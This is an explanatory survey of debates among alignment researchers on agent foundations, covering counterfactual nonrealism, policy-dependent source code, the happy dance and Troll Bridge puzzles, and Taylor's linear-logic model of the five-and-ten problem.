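Philosophers face a similar choice about ordinary actions if determinism is true. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) considers what would have happened if you had blinked once more than you did. The laws and the distant past together entail that you did not, so if both would have stayed the same, then had you blinked, you would not have blinked. On David Lewis's view, history would have been exactly the same until shortly before the blink, when a small miracle, probably in your head, would have violated an actual law. Dorr keeps the laws and argues that the past would have differed slightly, all the way back. Lewis doubted that such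 small differences could stay small. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as we like for any finite time. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions, but *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* disputes the attempt. Taylor's list leaves both Lewis's option and Dorr's open. But the blink requires a visible departure from actual history only just before it happens, while the robot's choice requires one before somebody finished writing its program, perhaps years earlier.

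### Which program instead of A?

Many programs take Y, and they may differ in everything else they do. A commenter argued that there is therefore no unique program B and no determinate answer to what would have happened had the robot taken Y. If so, the difficulty of judging other agents returns, because the robot and the engineer may have different alternatives in mind. The commenter saw why the view might appeal to someone who rejects only logical counterfactuals and accepts that there are facts about other kinds. Taylor confirmed that this was the motivation and conceded that the alternative program is underdetermined. Taylor said that the choice of program makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in some there is a family of programs the agent can assume, but that theoretical problems remain.

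Another commenter proposed that in the world where the robot takes Y, its program is A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. The proposal draws on Judea Pearl's "twin network" method for counterfactuals in causal models, which duplicates the model, makes the supposed change in the copy, and lets the two versions share whatever that change does not affect. The commenter had helped to extend the method to general computer programs. Taylor accepted A′ as one way to carry out the view, with minimal changes to the source code.

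The invented example shows a difficulty with the proposal. If "this situation" means reading "A", the smallest edit to A is program B in the table, which changes only that entry. But a robot running B reads "B", and on that reading it takes X, just as A would. The edit changes the robot's action only if it covers what the edited robot would read. The program could instead return Y whenever it reads its own name, but this is a larger change that the original proposal does not specify.

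The phrase "the smallest edit to A" also does not settle whether the edit changes copies of the program. Suppose the robot plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against another robot that runs A. If the edit changes only the first robot's program, its twin still acts as before, and defecting looks better, as it does under causal decision theory. If the edit changes both programs, the two robots act alike and cooperating looks better. A′ is a program with an inserted special case. Asked about Troll Bridge, a different problem, Taylor said that many ways of evaluating the supposition, such as inserting special cases into the code, are "stupid", and that the puzzle could punish them.

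A third commenter regarded choices of this kind as harmless. To ask what would have happened if a vase had not been broken, a reasoner must delete the fact that it was broken, and usually some related facts too. Different deletions can give different answers, and the commenter thought the reasoner's designer was free to choose which to use. Policy-dependent source code fits this pattern, since the agent deletes "my program is A" before it supposes that it takes Y. An engineer can pick a rule for deletions and build a machine that follows it, but Taylor wanted different agents to be able to agree about whether a choice was good, and for that they need a reason to use the same rule.

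### The repeated five-and-ten problem

Demski's most detailed objection concerns the worlds the agent must imagine. Suppose the agent has faced the five-and-ten problem often enough to learn that going left always pays $10 and going right always pays $5. Its program will go left again. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine having a program that goes right despite the same history.

The most probable world containing such a program may be very different from the real one. Perhaps programs that fail this simple test mostly exist in worlds where the test is extremely rare and where going right after such a history would probably pay $100. The agent would then go right because it expects more money in the imagined world, although the bill on the right is still worth $5 in the real one.

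Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have a worse form of the same problem. They require the agent to imagine that a program known to choose the best option returns a worse one. Taylor argued that it is more reasonable to conclude that the program was not a pure optimizer. An agent that forms a policy of going right on the hundredth turn should expect to learn that its code is not that of a pure optimizer.

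Demski thought this missed the point. The world in which the agent is not an optimizer may be better or worse than the real one for reasons that have little to do with the present choice. To show how this could do lasting damage, Demski imagined a series of "exception" programs. The Nth program goes right whenever at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds that produce these programs vary widely in their rewards, and one in ten is much better than anything achievable in the real world. The agent can then expect to find an exception program in one of these very good worlds by about N = 10.

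Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, its history matches the one on which that program goes right. Going left would prove that the agent is not the lucky one, so it goes right. Its share rises above a tenth, it goes left for a while, and the cycle repeats. It can never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. With the stated payoffs, it would average about

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50

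per turn instead of $10. Demski admitted to playing fast and loose with how such an agent might reason, since Taylor had not given a decision procedure, and called the outcome far from obvious.

In reply, Taylor distinguished two meanings of an agent's "utility function". It can mean the function U that the agent has in mind while it deliberates, or whatever function its actual behaviour maximizes, if there is one. An agent whose U favours left can imagine going right on the tenth turn in three ways: going right maximizes U after all, the agent maximizes some other function, or it does not maximize anything. A logical counterfactual commits the agent to the first, which Taylor considered the strangest. The other two may also be strange, but an agent with different aims or none is easy to imagine.

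Taylor accepted that exceptional choices could count as evidence about an agent's origins, since a process that produces complicated utility functions is more likely to produce such choices. This makes the case resemble the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats smoking as evidence that it has the lesion may abstain, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to have much in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat "what sort of agent I am" as a consequence of one's policy. However, Taylor was not sure of having the right concepts to go further.

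After this exchange, Demski found the direction more plausible but still expected it to fail for the reason given, and Demski's argument is the stronger one. Taylor's reply shows that a non-optimizer is easier to imagine than an optimizer that picks the worse option. But the agent needs to know how much it would get by taking the bill on the right, and the most natural world in which it is a non-optimizer might not have the same bills. Supposing that an optimizer picks the worse option is incoherent, but it is at least meant to leave the $5 where it is. A defender of Taylor's view could require that the imagined world keep the same bills, but that requirement does not follow from logical consistency alone. Taylor later came to think that the view works less well than it had seemed when the essay appeared.

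### The program as a predictor

Vanessa Kosoy proposed another way to understand the view, based on Kosoy's own theory of "quasi-Bayesian" agents. Researchers had usually started from an objective description of the universe, tried to locate everything in it that was logically correlated with the agent, and imagined the agent controlling all of it. Kosoy noted that nobody had found a rigorous definition that handles all the standard problems. A quasi-Bayesian agent keeps a set of beliefs that already says how the environment may respond to different policies, without ever arriving at an objective description. It judges each policy by the worst environment those beliefs allow and picks the policy that does best.

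Kosoy argued that, in this framework, the source code in Taylor's puzzle plays roughly the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Taylor agreed that learning "my program is A" is much like learning "the predictor expects me to do whatever A returns". Policy-dependent source code then corresponds to a predictor whose prediction varies with the policy the agent intends to follow. An agent comparing two policies imagines a different prediction for each, just as it would imagine different source code. Kosoy accepted the analogy in the sense that the worst environment also depends on the policy, and claimed that agents in this framework pay in counterfactual mugging and have no difficulty assessing one another's choices.

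The comparison makes the dependence on policy less mysterious, since Newcomb's problem already has an earlier event that matches a later choice. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) uses a similar device for determinism, treating deterministic laws as a highly accurate predictor that works out a person's choice from the initial conditions of the universe. The person may be confident of the laws and still have no idea what they predict, because nobody knows the initial conditions in enough detail. The robot that has read A, by contrast, has the predictor's method and can compute the prediction itself, given enough time.

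## Which kind of "if" a nonrealist agent should use

Taylor's nonrealist agent reasons with the material conditional. Demski thought that nonrealist agents should not, and offered two puzzles against using it, the happy dance problem and Troll Bridge. Demski suggested conditional probability instead, while Taylor later turned to linear logic, where using a premise consumes it.

### The happy dance problem

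Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits most of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant, describes an agent with an even chance of receiving a pile of money. If the agent gets the money, it can do a happy dance, but it would rather not because dancing is embarrassing. The agent expects that it will probably dance, and it compares two policies by conditioning its beliefs on a material conditional for each.

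| Outcome | Utility | Prior probability | Given "money → dance" | Given "money → no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Money and dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | | $400 | $167 |

The agent decides to dance, which is the worse policy. Dancing doesn't make the money more likely, so the agent should compare ½ × $900 = $450 with ½ × $1,000 = $500. But conditioning on a material conditional only deletes the one outcome that violates it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Since the agent expected to dance, deleting "money and dance" removes most of the worlds in which it gets money, so not dancing seems to make the money less likely.

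A commenter asked why a sensible agent would expect to dance. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem with the example, but answered that better self-knowledge might not help. Suppose the agent is certain that it will dance if it gets the money. Conditioning on "money → no dance" then leaves only worlds without money, worth $0, while dancing is worth $450. The agent therefore dances, as it expected. An agent certain that it won't dance is also right, and does better. One could tell the agent to adopt the better of the two self-confirming beliefs, but Demski pointed out that comparing policies this way requires something richer than a single probability distribution.

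An earlier repair sets the probability of dancing given money to one or zero without changing the probability of money. This gives the right answer in the happy dance problem but the wrong one in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, where the predictor supplies the money only if the agent would take one box on seeing it. There, the policy ought to affect the probability of money. Garrabrant suggested adding a basic conditional about what the agent's code does on each input, which can be true even in worlds where that input never arrives. This conditional is independent of the money in the happy dance problem and correlated with it in Newcomb's, so the agent answers both problems correctly. Demski admitted it was unclear where the agent's beliefs about such correlations would come from.

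Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on the money. The agent then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski agreed that after the update "money → dance" amounts to "dance", so the difficulty arises only for updateless agents.

That is enough to defend nonrealism combined with timeless decision theory. But it restricts a nonrealist who wants to pay in counterfactual mugging by choosing a policy before the coin lands, because "heads → pay" is the kind of sentence that misleads the agent here. Such an agent would do better to condition on what its program returns on the input "heads". Taylor already accepts that as an ordinary logical fact, and it is close to Garrabrant's basic conditional.

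### Troll Bridge

Updating first doesn't help with the other puzzle, which Sam Eisenstat devised and Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the payoff will be −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does this if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, using a design that avoids the usual spurious counterfactuals.

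Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. From the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
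5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. That is, □C → C.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent finds this proof, compares −10 with a guaranteed 0, and wades through the stream. If PA is consistent, the troll's condition for blowing up the bridge is not met, and C is true only because the agent doesn't cross.

An agent that acts only on proofs can partly justify its refusal to cross, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that this agent ends up certain of disaster when it ought to be unsure. The probabilistic version removes that justification. The agent now follows a chicken rule, immediately taking any action to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility, staying off the bridge in a tie. If the chicken rule makes the agent cross, the troll blows up the bridge.

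Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. It would never cross to maximize utility, so if it does cross, the chicken rule must have made it, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain. An agent that learns from experience may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop.

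One commenter thought the reasoning was sane: if the agent could cross only by proving itself consistent, and only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, it had better not cross. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player working out where a move leads must not start from "I would have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my game will be terrible". The player can only tell whether a move is mad by working out its consequences, and might otherwise avoid a good move just because avoiding it has made it look mad. Demski didn't think this principle was enough to get an agent across the bridge, but it does count against the agent's belief that the bridge would explode.

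Troll Bridge is the more damaging of Demski's two puzzles. Taylor conceded that it is a problem for approaches that play chicken, and that nonrealism probably needs to play chicken. An agent that reasons with material conditionals can wrongly conclude that it should take the $5 if it lacks the chicken rule, but adding the rule can lead it to conclude that it shouldn't cross a safe bridge.

### Conditional probability as a basic notion

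In a comment on Taylor's essay in April 2020, Demski argued that conditional probability suits nonrealism better than the material conditional. The agent would ask how likely each payoff is given that it takes an action, without assuming any fact about actions it doesn't take. However, the standard definition is a ratio,

P(Q | a) = P(Q and a) / P(a),

and this ratio follows the material conditional too closely. Once the agent has proved "if I cross, I get −10", its conditional expectation for crossing is −10 as well. Demski therefore proposed to treat conditional probability as basic and drop the ratio as its definition, an idea that owes something to Alan Hájek.

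An agent can cross the bridge if it has counterfactual expectations that no proof can change. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers a view on which almost any counterfactual expectations are rational, provided they agree with what happens when the agent does take the action. But he argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

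Conditional and counterfactual expectations can differ in Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Conditional on taking one box, it expects $10. If it reasons causally, it treats the contents as already fixed, so its counterfactual expectation for taking one box is only ½ × $10 = $5.

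Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract for 20 cents. The contract pays the agent's winnings minus $5 if the agent takes one box, and nothing otherwise. The agent values the contract at ½ × ($10 − $5) = $2.50 and buys it. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations, under which the contract is worth $5 − $5 = $0 if it takes one box and nothing if it takes two. It therefore sells, and loses 10 cents on the two trades whichever option it chooses. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) likewise describes a single choice in which causal decision theory loses money in expectation, and extends it to a sequence of bets with a sure loss.

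The argument works only for actions the agent thinks it might take. An agent certain that it would take both boxes would pay nothing for a contract about taking one. Critics asked Demski where a deterministic agent's uncertainty about its own action comes from. Demski accepted that the argument fails when the agent knows what it will do, but thought realistic agents seldom know this with certainty.

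So the agent needs expectations that agree with its conditional ones in practice but that a proof can't automatically overturn. Demski's idea can be explained with bets. A bookmaker can build a bet on Q given a by combining a bet on "Q and a" with a bet on "not a" that returns the stake if a doesn't happen. A proof of a → Q then fixes the price, because "a and not Q" becomes worthless. Demski would instead make the conditional bet a single contract that traders can't split. A proof would not force its price to change, and a trader who relied on the proof could profit only if a happened.

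This blocks the Troll Bridge argument at the step about why the agent crossed. Even if PA had proved crossing fatal, the agent might still have crossed because it expected to get 10. That isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge stays up, and assuming such a proof no longer implies that crossing is fatal. Because no such proof appears, the agent's ordinary conditional expectation can also stay at 10, leaving no gap between the two kinds of expectation for the bookmaker to exploit. They differ only under the supposition that PA has proved crossing fatal.

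Demski had not built an agent that works this way, and remarked that the inseparable contract "sounds like a huge hack". The proposal also departs further from the ratio definition than most philosophers who reject that definition would, since they generally keep the ratio wherever P(a) is above zero. A commenter worried that if the basic conditionals come from a system that behaves enough like logic, the troll could watch for inconsistency in that system instead. Demski agreed that this was serious. The proposal identifies which step a solution could reject, but does not yet explain how an agent could get the expectations it needs.

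In the same essay, Demski separates two ideas that Taylor's nonrealism combines. One is that counterfactual beliefs are subjective, with few constraints on what an agent may rationally believe. The other is that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. Demski was surprised to see the two treated as closely related, because the first allows an agent to cross the bridge and the second stops it from crossing. But Demski also wanted to combine them, by requiring subjective expectations to match conditional ones wherever experience can test them.

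Actions with probability zero remain a difficulty. Demski's later essay *coherent care* notes that if an agent correctly gives probability zero to actions it won't choose, evidential decision theory can't evaluate those actions. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein (2025) give a reason to think this is appropriate. They say a model of an agent should include every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own actions, and should never force the agent to consider what the agent thinks is impossible.

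Leonard Savage's decision theory fails both requirements. It assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts, and it makes the agent rank every possible pairing of circumstances with consequences, such as "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't". Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein prefer the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which treats acts, circumstances and outcomes all as propositions and includes only those the agent thinks possible. This suits nonrealism because an agent that has ruled out Y no longer has to say what would happen if Y were true.

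However, the framework doesn't prevent the agent from ruling out an action too early. If the agent becomes certain that it will take the $5, it stops considering the $10. The framework also doesn't settle whether to use evidential or causal decision theory. Its expected utilities are still ratios, so a proof that crossing is fatal would still lower them. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein present it as a starting point and do not claim that it solves the problems of embedded agents.

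### Linear implication

In May 2020, Taylor instead modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced. *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic* (Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues, 1994) explains that linear logic keeps account of resources by removing the classical rules of contraction, which lets a reasoner use a premise more than once, and weakening, which lets a reasoner leave a premise unused. In Taylor's illustration, a vending machine has one rule that turns $1 into a candy bar and another that turns $1 into a gumball. Someone with one dollar can use either rule but not both, because the first purchase spends the dollar.

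The model has four rules. In them, M is the agent's program, Ret(M, x) means that M returns x, and A ⊗ B means that one has A and B together.

- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
- MachineFive: ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
- MachineTen: ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")

The agent begins with one Start and looks for a proof that gets it from Start to End with as much money as possible. Under a standard correspondence between proofs and programs, a proof is also a plan, and using TakeTen in the proof means taking the $10 when the agent carries out the plan. TakeTen consumes the only Start, so the agent can't also use TakeFive, which needs one too.

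ITookFive and ITookTen are ordinary classical propositions, which the agent can copy or discard. The rules MachineFive and MachineTen turn them into facts about M, which is how the model expresses "my program is M". The agent takes the $10 and then learns that M returns "Ten". It can't use these rules to find out what M returns before it acts. In problems like the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff depends on what a program returns, the agent's plan can include what the program returns as a consequence of its action.

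The agent can't derive both what happens if it takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10 from a single Start, since each derivation uses up Start. In that sense the logic contains no counterfactuals. But someone building a proof can choose to end it with $5 or with $10, and both proofs are valid. Taylor concludes that counterfactuals belong to the proof system, which is the agent's map, and not to the world it describes. The map allows more possibilities than can actually happen, and the agent's plan selects one of them.

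This works only if the agent can't find out what M returns before it acts. Taylor notes that the model would fail if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run M for that long, learn its own action and do the opposite, producing a contradiction. The model does allow M to run forever, in which case the agent never acts and no fact of the form Ret(M, x) becomes available.

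If the agent somehow becomes assured in advance that M returns "Five", it can plan to take the $10, use MachineTen to derive that M returns "Ten", and reach a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including a payoff of $1,000,000. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff would therefore take the $10, so the assurance can't have been correct. But an agent that noticed instead that taking the $10 also "guarantees" the worst possible payoff might take the $5, which would make the assurance correct.

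Taylor says this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution. Since that solution amounts to the chicken rule, linear logic doesn't appear to protect against Troll Bridge.

Demski asked what Taylor's model added. Others had suggested using linear logic to block spurious counterfactuals by letting the agent use its chosen action only once, but Taylor's model relied on a known solution. Demski also thought linear logic might make matters worse, because an agent that could use "my program outputs one-box" only once couldn't apply it both to the predictor's reasoning and to its own choice. Taylor's model avoids this problem only because it treats the program's output classically.

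Taylor answered that the linear model needs no infinite search for proofs, handles problems with several steps more elegantly, and works even when the agent doesn't know its own program, although the agent then can't account for what depends on that program. Taylor also thought the model was better motivated, because each of its rules describes a move the agent can make or something it can be assured of afterwards, while it isn't obvious why an agent should search for material conditionals.

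Chris Leong raised a related doubt in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*. Leong thought that spurious counterfactuals arise only because decision theorists use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one, and that almost any other formalism would avoid them, so avoiding them is weak evidence for a theory. Taylor replied that spurious counterfactuals were never the main target. The aim was a well-defined mathematical framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that its choices match the output of a particular program.

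Taylor argued that the main alternatives struggle to provide this. If an evidential agent is certain that it will take the $5, it has no defined expectation for the $10. A causal agent imagines physically impossible events, so its reasoning goes wrong if a demon would destroy the universe whenever something violated the laws of physics, even though nothing ever does. Taylor's answer is convincing on this narrower aim, because the linear model shows that an agent can treat two actions as open and still believe that one fixed program determines which it takes. Taylor's answer is less successful as a reply to Demski, because it adds no new defence against the proofs that mislead agents.

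### How Taylor's view changed

Until shortly before "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals" appeared in April 2020, Taylor was a counterfactual nonrealist. The essay itself favours policy-dependent source code.

By the linear logic post in May, Taylor had moved back towards nonrealism, though without confidence. The linear model gave a precise sense in which counterfactuals do and don't exist, and Taylor was now less worried about nonrealism's difficulties, including how to judge other agents. Taylor also found policy-dependent source code less appealing than before, because it needs a separate deterministic universe for each program the agent might have had, while the linear model needs only one.

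Taylor has kept to that assessment. A commenter on a September 2023 essay by Wei Dai asked whether Taylor still endorsed the linear logic post. Taylor said yes and listed "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals" as further reading, noting that policy-dependent source code works less well than it had seemed when Taylor wrote that post.
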